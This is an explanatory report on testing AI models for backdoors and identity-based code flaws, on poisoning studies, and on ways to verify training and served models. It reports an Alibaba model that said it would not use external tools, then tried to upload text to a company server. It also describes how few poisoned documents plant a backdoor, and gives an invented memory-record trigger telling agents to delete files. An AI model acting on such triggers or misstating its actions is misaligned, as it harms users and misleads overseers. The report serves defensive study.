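Language models can write different code when a prompt changes in trivial ways, so a difference in the code may have nothing to do with the customer's nationality. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check. The researchers, most of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran 30.7 million short programs from seven models. They kept the programming tasks the same and varied the identity assigned to the models, using 112 countries, 234 occupations and 20 gender labels.

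Their main test shuffles the customer labels. Suppose a model writes one program three times for an American customer and three times for a Chinese one, and two of the American programs and one of the Chinese programs have a flaw. There are 20 ways to label three of the six programs American, and 10 of them put at least two of the three flawed programs in that group. If the label made no difference, a difference at least this large in the same direction would therefore occur half the time. With ten times as many programs in the same proportions, it would occur only about 1% of the time.

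For each type of label, Eren and colleagues measured how much the average results varied from one label to another. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times within each task and divided the original variation by the variation after shuffling. A ratio of 1 means the results varied between labels no more than they would by chance.

Each country had relatively few programs, so its average varied more by luck. Before correcting for this, country seemed to matter most to how closely the code resembled a reference solution in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test set. After the correction, the median ratio was 1.00 for country and 1.29 for occupation. The effect of occupation was tiny, though, and the occupations with the best and worst results changed from model to model.

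These results don't refute the studies of Chinese models, because Eren and colleagues tested no Chinese models, didn't measure security, and used ordinary country names rather than politically charged groups. Their method can still be applied to Chinese models.

Shuffling can show that two prompts give different results, but not that the customer's identity is the reason. Eren and colleagues say that showing this requires testing several wordings of each identity, with repeated runs of each. Suppose five ways of describing an American agency produce flaws in 20%, 35%, 50%, 30% and 40% of programs, for an average of 35%. Five descriptions of a neutral customer produce flaws in 15%, 45%, 30%, 25% and 35%, for an average of 30%. The averages differ by 5 points, but the rates within each group differ by up to 30 points, so the 5-point difference is probably not due to the customer's identity.

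CrowdStrike's design comes closest to meeting these requirements. CrowdStrike repeated every prompt and paired some places with several kinds of customer, such as a bank or a control system. It could shuffle the labels in its existing data and check whether mentioning Tibet lowers security for every kind of customer. It would still need to test different wordings for the political groups.

Booz Allen's comparison is weaker because "for a United States federal agency" differs from a blank description in naming a country, naming a government and adding words. The design also included a Chinese government agency, a local restaurant and a personal blog. Any of these would have been a better comparison, but the appendix gives no results for them. It also describes two nearly identical prompts for engineers, one at a Chinese telecoms company and one at an American company, but does not report the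 difference in results. Hirundo's comparison of two contractors is better than one with a blank description, though one wording for each country would not be enough.

### Planting, censorship, biased data or chance

Censorship training is the most plausible reason DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for some groups. Its refusals and written reasoning show that it treats Falun Gong as a forbidden subject, and its code got worse for groups the Chinese government treats similarly. If the model has learned negative associations with certain groups, it should also write worse code for other groups with a bad reputation. CrowdStrike could check this because its list included the Islamic State.

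The same explanation fits Qwen3-Coder less well, because working for an American agency is not a forbidden subject in China. Censorship also doesn't always make code worse. Kimi refused about a third of the sensitive tasks, but its code was no less secure for a US agency than for an unspecified customer.

Another possible explanation is biased training data. If most public code that mentions government agencies is old, a model might write in an older and less secure style whenever a prompt mentions one. A researcher could test this by training two models on data that differ only in that code. An American model can also respond to the customer's identity. Claude's vulnerability score was 18% lower when it worked for the US government. Booz Allen presents this result as a contrast with Qwen3-Coder, but by the standard it applies to Qwen3-Coder, a customer in another country could ask why the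 code Claude writes for it should be less secure.

Chance probably explains part of the 130%, because Booz Allen scored so few programs. It is less likely to explain all of it, because Hirundo also found more flaws for an American customer.

Deliberate planting would also produce more flaws for a chosen target, but a saboteur wants flaws that he can find and use before others do. CrowdStrike describes ordinary mistakes that any criminal could exploit, such as an administrator's page that anyone could open. Code that doesn't run is no use to a saboteur. Planting is therefore less likely in those examples, although a careful saboteur might choose common mistakes so that they looked accidental.

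More tests of the same kind can't distinguish careful sabotage from accidental bias. That distinction would require evidence about the training, such as training examples that pair American customers with flawed code, or records showing who added those examples and why. Nobody has published such evidence for any of these models.

Developers can protect themselves without knowing the cause. They can leave the customer's name and country out of the prompt when the task doesn't need them, although a model that reads a company's files may still infer who the customer is. They can also check the code for flaws, which is necessary with any model because even the two best models in Veracode's test failed more than a quarter of the time.

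Results for one model may not apply to its successors. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports that Alibaba added security checks to the training of Qwen4-Max, which it released in November 2026. Alibaba has not published the model's weights, so outsiders can test its answers but can't search the weights for a trigger.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

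In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere, which develops competing models, reported that another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote that it would not use external tools, then tried to upload a short piece of test text to an Alibaba server. The attempt failed because Cohere's test computer had no internet connection.

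IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* says that the model made such attempts in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A service handling 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts in that time. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

Outside researchers favoured the innocent explanation. Developers train such models on thousands of practice tasks, and if many of those tasks stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, critics also objected that Cohere had typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it, which steers the model towards an answer. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without this help, and it has published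 its records and a script for reproducing the behaviour.

A habit learned in training seems more likely than a backdoor, because the model sent harmless text to an address that anyone could trace to its maker. But such a habit could also leak confidential files, so a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers shouldn't assume that its data will stay there. Blocking the model's internet access prevents such uploads whatever their cause.

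### What the US government has tested

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST, to assess AI systems from rival countries for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, including possible backdoors.

CAISI has mostly tested Chinese models for things other than hidden backdoors. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on capability and cost, tested how easily outsiders could misuse them, and counted how often they repeated the Chinese government's claims. It later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship.

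CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. It then measured two kinds of security:

- **Agent hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while doing a job. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used a program to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.
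- **Safeguards.** GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models.

None of these tests looked for a planted trigger. The hijacking test measures whether an outsider can misuse a model that has no backdoor. A model could resist every hijacking attempt and still respond to a secret phrase that lets its maker misuse it. Poor safeguards aren't evidence of a backdoor, since anyone can see and exploit them.

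CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it could have used methods such as trigger reconstruction, which require that access. The report also includes no comparison of the code GLM-5.2 writes for American and Chinese customers. A clean result from such tests would not rule out a backdoor, but it would address the question in the Action Plan more directly than a mathematics score.

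### Bans and the reverse suspicion

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. They found that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is correct, but it reflects a limit of testing that applies to American models as well.

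The committees also worry about dependence on cheap Chinese models, which they compare to America's earlier use of Huawei equipment. They accuse Chinese developers of copying American models and warn that criminals can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. They want the United States to develop a competitive alternative and keep better track of which models companies use. Better records would be useful even if no model has a backdoor, because anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product.

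In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order also bans the agencies from buying services developed with DeepSeek, according to the Indian Express.

A government can justify banning Chinese models from its own systems without proof of a backdoor. It may reasonably decide that it can't rule one out and that the Chinese government could force the developer to cooperate. But the published tests don't show that Chinese models contain planted backdoors, and officials shouldn't cite those tests as if they did.

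Broader bans also harm security in some ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried a model from another American company, but turned to a Chinese model because the American model's guardrails made it of little use for defence. Supporters of open weights, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, also oppose treating these models as suspect. Buyers can examine an open-weight model from China in ways that most closed American models don't allow.

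Chinese officials have raised the same suspicion about American technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American legislators for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers.

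The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. A proposal to require tracking in future chips doesn't show that existing ones have it. Nvidia's denial doesn't prove that the chip has no backdoor, and a Chinese buyer can't check the circuits without the design file.

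## Reproducing or proving how a model was trained

Evidence about how the model was trained is missing for Qwen3-Coder. A developer can provide such evidence by publishing everything that went into the model, so that outsiders can repeat the training, or by proving that the training followed a stated procedure.

### What outsiders can repeat

Most models that people call open are only open-weight. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and settings, and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

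| Published | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and search it for triggers |
| Training data | Search for poisoned examples |
| Code and settings, with the data | Repeat the whole training run |
| Intermediate checkpoints as well | Repeat part of the run |

The best-known fully open models are Olmo, from the American non-profit Ai2, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, and InfoQ (2025) reports that anyone can download all its checkpoints and datasets. Ai2 added the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. According to the supercomputing centre's announcement (CSCS, 2026), the training data, code and development process of Apertus 1.5 are also open.

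Repeating these runs is expensive. According to *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Version 1.0 of the larger, 70-billion-parameter Apertus model trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* says that version 1.5 continued from there with 2 trillion more. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and an H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second, so repeating the training on all 17 trillion tokens would cost roughly $10 million at the same price. Repeating only the last 2 trillion would cost a little over $1 million, but would mean trusting version 1.0's weights without reproducing them.

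Intermediate checkpoints make spot checks affordable. If an outsider divides the Olmo 3 Think run into 1,000 equal stretches, each costs about $2,750 to repeat, so repeating 29 chosen at random costs about $80,000. If the developer cheated in a tenth of the stretches, those 29 would have a 95% chance of including a bad one. If the developer cheated in only one, the 29 checks would miss it 97% of the time.

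### Why two honest runs differ

An outsider who repeats the training on different hardware will almost certainly get slightly different weights, because computers round after each addition and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 after each addition and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then rounds 1.008 up to 1.01.

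A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and then adds the partial results. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs, and delays in reading from memory can also change the order of addition. Each small difference in the result affects every later step.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, random seed and settings for repeatable arithmetic. Repeated runs on one type of GPU produced identical weights, but the weights differed between types. Models that differ in this way can have the same overall accuracy and still give different answers to particular inputs.

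Exact reproduction therefore requires the same data in the same order, the same software, the same random numbers and the same order of additions. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that fixes the order of additions on any GPU. For large matrix multiplications, this adds less than 30% to the running time.

Accepting an approximate match is risky. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a 2021 scheme called proof-of-learning, in which the developer hands over checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint and accepts the next if its weights are close enough to the result. Other researchers later forged such records by exploiting the margin the scheme allows for honest differences.

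### Finding the first disputed step

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a way to get identical weights from different GPUs. Their scheme is optimistic, meaning the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the training.

In each step, the trainer and auditor calculate with more digits than they need and round the result of every layer. This usually removes the tiny differences between their GPUs, but not always. Suppose they round to two decimal places, and the trainer gets 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, while the auditor gets 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor then rounds down too.

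The auditor shouldn't copy the trainer's rounding direction every time. If the trainer gets 0.11999 and the auditor gets 0.12001, the trainer rounds up to 0.12 and the auditor rounds down to 0.12. An auditor who copied "up" would get 0.13. The trainer therefore records a direction only if a result is far enough from its rounded value, and otherwise records "ignore".

For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, these records took up at least 91 MB per step after compression. The full run had about 78,000 steps, so it would need about 7 terabytes. But the auditor had to correct only about 25 roundings per step.

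To find where a dispute began, the two sides compare hashes:

1. At regular intervals, each side hashes its current weights. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one is left. If the two final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints.
2. If they don't match, the two sides compare the hashes one level down and follow the earliest one that differs. They repeat this until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
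3. A judge starts from the checkpoint before it and repeats only the training between the two.

Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the trainer added poisoned examples just before the sixth. The hash covering checkpoints 1 to 4 matches, but the one covering 5 and 6 doesn't. Checkpoint 5 matches, so the judge repeats the training from 5 to 6. With 1,024 checkpoints, the search takes ten rounds. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

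Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights with every pairing of the three GPU types, both when training ResNet-50 from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. Their method took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. They left training across many machines for future work. The larger Apertus model is about 600 times the size of that GPT-2. *Verde* adapts the same kind of dispute to large language models. It takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training, because at least two parties must do the work.

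The auditor needs the weights and the data, which many companies won't share. A dishonest trainer could also choose some of the recorded roundings to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, but they haven't proved it. In their tests, rounding more coarsely made every correction unnecessary, so an auditor could insist on coarser rounding and ignore the records.

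### Checking for particular training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's methods uses the fact that models temporarily overfit, doing unusually well on examples they have just seen. If a checkpoint does no better on the examples the trainer claims to have just used than on similar unseen ones, the trainer probably didn't use the claimed examples.

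Their procedures caught all known attacks from proof-of-learning research. But the overfitting test can only check examples that the verifier has, so a trainer who used all the declared data and secretly added a few poisoned documents would still pass. Srivastava and colleagues also object that models may not always overfit in this way.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A trainer who wants to keep the weights and data private can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the data and weights, and then proves that the stated calculation was carried out on them.

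Much of that calculation consists of long sums, which a verifier can check without adding them up, using a method called sumcheck. For example, if f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the trainer claims a sum of 11.

1. The trainer sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 30. The trainer sends h(y) = f(4, y) = 9 + 12y, and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 9 + 21 = 30.
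3. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and computes h(5) = 69. This must equal f(4, 5) = 1 + 8 + 60 = 69, which the verifier can check against the commitments.

A trainer who claimed 12 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 2 + 8x. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so a random number from a range of about 2^254 will almost never land where the false line matches the true one. The trainer would then have to send another false line in the second step, and the last check would almost certainly fail. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

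The trainer's side takes much more computation. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. Later systems handle bigger models by proving less. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also proves LoRA steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses, but not how the model was trained.

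| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million weights | 22 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 minutes for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

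Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured zkLoRA's overhead. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a training step took 38 seconds with a 64-token text, 5,000 times as long as the step itself, and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, 11,100 times as long. The longest proof they report for a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds. If the factor of 5,000 applied to the whole Olmo 3 Think run, the proof would cost nearly $14 billion. This is only a rough estimate, since full training differs from LoRA, but it shows that the method is far from covering a large model's training.

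zkLLMPoT is cheaper because its cost doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The trainer commits to the weights before seeing the auditor's texts and so can't adjust the model to them. But a backdoored model can still score well if none of the texts contains the trigger.

Proof software can also have bugs. Xia and colleagues found that proofs from a public version of zkLLM, a related system for proving a model's answers, still passed after someone changed the weight values.

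### When the data are poisoned

Repeating a model's training, or proving how it was done, can show at most that certain weights came from certain data and code. If the data are poisoned, a faithful rerun reproduces the backdoor, just as rebuilding xz from its release archive would have done.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

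The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers had expected that larger models might not need more examples than smaller ones, because larger models learn from fewer.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the 13-billion-parameter models trained on. The same number would be 0.0000028% of Apertus 1.0's 15 trillion tokens, or one token in about 36 million. If ordinary documents are about as long, someone who read a million of them at random would have less than a 3% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor at that scale.

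A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish would be of little use to a saboteur, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. But Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and another that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

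The researchers created the German backdoor by resuming the training of Pythia, an older open model, from a checkpoint halfway through. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published everything needed to continue the run. Only a few hundred of the full run's more than 140,000 steps needed poisoned data, so spot checks could easily miss such an attack. Training on clean data afterwards slowly weakened the backdoor.

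Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not 250 as a general figure. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach Qwen3-4B, an agent model, to make hidden calls to outside tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived later clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when 0.1% of the original data was poisoned. In a set of 100 billion tokens, that is about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues used. The researchers also tried lower rates, but with only one run per setting. For much simpler models, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) that a single poisoned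 example can be enough.

Publishing the training data lets anyone search it, even years later, when someone discovers a new kind of data poisoning. For private data, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. An auditor could ask how often a suspicious phrase appears, but would need to know which phrase to ask about.

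### Fixing the random seed in public

Even with clean data, a trainer can influence a model through the random numbers that set its starting weights and the order of its training examples. If the trainer rigs those numbers, as in the backdoor that Goldwasser and her co-authors designed, repeating the training with the same numbers reproduces the backdoor.

Choi and colleagues therefore propose a way for a trainer to commit verifiably to a random seed in advance. The seed should also come from a source the trainer doesn't control:

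1. The trainer publishes hashes of the data, code and settings.
2. Afterwards, a public lottery or a joint ceremony produces the seed, as some cryptographers have proposed for curve constants.
3. A published generator turns the seed into every random number that the training uses.

A trainer who knew the seed in advance could adjust the data to suit it, and one who chose the seed could try many and keep the model that best served a hidden purpose. Trying many seeds would be very expensive for a model the size of Olmo 3 Think but affordable for a short round of fine-tuning. The rules must also cover failed runs, because a trainer who can abandon a run and ask for a new seed gets another try.

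### Models with unverified ancestors

Developers often start from another model's weights or train on text generated by another model. They also use models to filter data and score answers. A complete check would have to cover all of these models.

If a company trains model B on 100,000 answers from model A and proves every step, the proof shows that B learned from those answers, but not how A was trained or whether A has a backdoor. If A is open-weight, outsiders can run it again and confirm that it gives those answers, but they can't repeat its training. If A is a closed service, they may not be able to reproduce even the answers. Reading the answers might not reveal a problem either, since in one experiment a model picked up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers.

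The same gap affects proofs of LoRA fine-tuning, which take the original model as given. Using a fully open ancestor model avoids this gap. For example, Ai2 made Bolmo by adapting Olmo 3 with a short additional training run, so an outsider can examine Olmo 3's data and training as well. A developer could help buyers by listing every model that supplied weights, text, filters or scores, with a hash of each model's weights where available. Buyers could then see which ancestors they still have to take on trust.

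## Knowing what a closed AI service runs

A published hash helps only people who have a file to compare it with. Customers of a closed AI service don't have the file, because they only send text over the internet and get text back. The operator can also change any part of the system between two requests.

Customers can't see the weights or the operator's standing instructions. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorized change to those instructions. Customers also can't see which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a program called a router chose between a faster and a slower model for each question. The model may also receive text from search engines and other tools without the customer seeing it.

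The operator can also replace the model after an examiner has finished. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering users. A clean test result applies only to the version the examiner tested, so customers need a way to tell whether they are still getting that version.

### Comparing answers statistically

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so two honest copies can answer the same question differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers:

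1. The customer sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the customer counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. The customer adds the average count within the reference's answers to the average within the service's answers, then subtracts twice the average between the two groups. If both run the same model, the result should be close to 0.
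4. To see how far from 0 chance can take it, the customer repeats the calculation many times with two batches from the reference. If fewer than 5% of these results are as large as the original one, the customer concludes that the models differ.

Suppose the reference produces "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service produces "a dog sat" and "the dog ran". The reference's two answers match each other in two word positions, and the service's two match in one. The four pairings of a reference answer with a service answer match in 1, 1, 0 and 2 positions, an average of 1. Adding the two within-group counts and subtracting twice this average gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A real test needs far more than four answers.

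With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had altered. Some had quantized weights, which are stored with fewer digits to save money. Others put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, in their text. The test also had a better than even chance of detecting a model fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples.

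In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The test would have flagged only one or two by chance. A provider can cause such differences by cutting costs or getting a setting wrong, so they don't suggest sabotage. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from OpenAI's.

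A customer who checks a service by comparing its answers with a reference has to trust the reference. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model to produce one, but only the developer has a closed model's weights. The customer of a closed service can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, or this month's answers with last month's, but can't compare the service with the weights that an examiner saw.

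A match also covers only the prompts in the sample, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating it as proof of faithful service. A dishonest operator could recognize common test questions and send them to the genuine model. If a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase and leaves other answers unchanged, the test will miss it. The test might still catch a careless saboteur, because fine-tuning a backdoor into a model can shift its ordinary answers.

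### Repeating a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers by computing them again:

1. The operator publishes a hash of the weights and the software.
2. With each answer, the operator gives the customer a signed receipt that fixes the full input, including hidden instructions and tool results, the random seed and the output.
3. The customer picks some receipts at random and sends them to the auditor.
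4. The auditor confirms that the weights match the published hash, repeats the calculations and compares the outputs.

Checking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the auditor already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together instead of producing them one by one. If 300 random checks all match, the auditor can conclude only that the operator used another model for fewer than 1% of answers, by the 3/n rule. A customer who fears being singled out can have all their own answers checked.

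A fixed seed removes the operator's freedom to choose the next word. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "no" 30% and "maybe" 20%. "No" then covers the range from 0.5 to 0.8, so if the seed produces the number 0.64, the next word must be "no". Without a fixed seed, the operator could pick any of the three words and claim it was chosen at random.

Rounding complicates the comparison. If the seed gives 0.50001, and the range for "yes" ends at 0.50000 on the operator's computer but at 0.50002 on the auditor's, the two computers will choose different words even if the operator is honest. This can happen even on identical chips, because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times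 with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests didn't matter, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Without such deterministic software, an auditor has to accept small mismatches, which a dishonest operator could exploit.

If an auditor reruns a sampled request on the committed weights and gets the same answer, the match proves that those weights produced the answer from the recorded input. The customer must trust the auditor, since the weights are secret. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the auditor in principle, but for large models, generating the proof takes far longer than generating the answer. Neither method reveals a backdoor in the committed weights. If a sampled request contained the trigger, the auditor would get the same harmful answer and report a match.

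### Attestation by the hardware

A server can also prove what software it has loaded, using a chip with a built-in private key. This is known as hardware attestation:

1. The chip's maker certifies the public key that matches the chip's private key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs.
3. The chip signs these hashes together with an encryption key that belongs to that server.
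4. The customer's device checks the signature and looks for the hashes in a public log of permitted software. The log's design lets outsiders notice if the operator alters or removes an old entry.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and its devices send data only to servers running software that is in the log. Requests go through an outside company's relay that hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to steer one person to a compromised server. Apple built the system to keep users' data private, not to certify models.

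Users have to trust Apple, which makes the chips, the phones and the software that checks the log, but they don't have to trust the staff who run the servers. Other services can use chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, so that the operator and the chipmaker are different companies. But the operator still has physical access to the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers by placing a device that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. An operator with such a key can forge an attestation.

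If the log includes a hash of the weights, and the hardware is sound, customers can use attestation to confirm that they have the model an examiner tested. Attestation can't show that the model has no backdoor, because a server that loads a backdoored model will still produce a valid signature.

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proposes a way to prove a property of the weights themselves, though only for a small add-on to a public model. Suppose a safety monitor watches two of the model's activations, a and b, but not a third, c. An add-on that reads 2a + 3b uses only activations the monitor can see, but one that reads 2a + 3b + c could respond to a signal hidden in c. The publisher gives a zero-knowledge proof that the add-on reads only a and b. The proofs took 6.4 to 48 seconds to make and less than 0.4 seconds to check.

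This rules out one place to hide a backdoor, but not harmful behaviour in general. The add-on could still respond to a trigger in a or b that nobody recognizes. The proof applies only to a particular file, so customers of a hosted service would also need attestation that the server has loaded that file.

### Triggers outside the model

Modern services give models memory, documents and tools, and any of these can contain the condition that activates a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists possible triggers such as the name of a tool, the model's current permissions and details built up over several turns of a conversation. An examiner who tests the model only in a chat window will never create some of these conditions.

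A backdoor can also be outside the model's weights. In an invented example from the same paper, a shared memory record contains an instruction for a company's AI agents to delete every file they can reach when certain subjects come up together. Months later, an ordinary-looking email mentions those subjects. The model could be clean, and an attestation made when the server started wouldn't cover a record added later. The paper found no public report of a complete attack of this kind.

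The way an operator runs the weights can also trigger a backdoor. In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues made models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once a user had quantized them. A saboteur could in principle also exploit rounding differences between chips, by adjusting the weights so that a tiny difference changes the answer on one type of chip but not another. Examiners should therefore test a model with the precision, hardware, tools and instructions that customers will get.

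### What outside examiners can see

Customers can't do most of this themselves, so they depend on examiners the companies let in. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government test major models before and after release. CAISI is now the centre responsible. Its tests of Chinese models covered ability, hijacking and safeguards but not planted triggers. Its first joint reports on American models, produced with the British government's institute, also covered abilities and safeguards.

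METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked under several arrangements. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, mainly to see how much it could speed up AI research. METR's summary doesn't include an assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR had more access in other projects. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning the models write before answering.

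In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Both also signed a White House accord on external auditors, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out is voluntary. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms for METR's six staff and for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The table compares these with METR's other recent work at Anthropic:

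| Examiner | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Inputs and outputs for 10 business days | Effect on AI research |
| METR, August to October 2026 | Training and computing data, results for unreleased models, staff interviews | Speed of AI progress at Anthropic |
| METR, embedded team | Offices, company computers and many internal systems, but not model architecture or customer data | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
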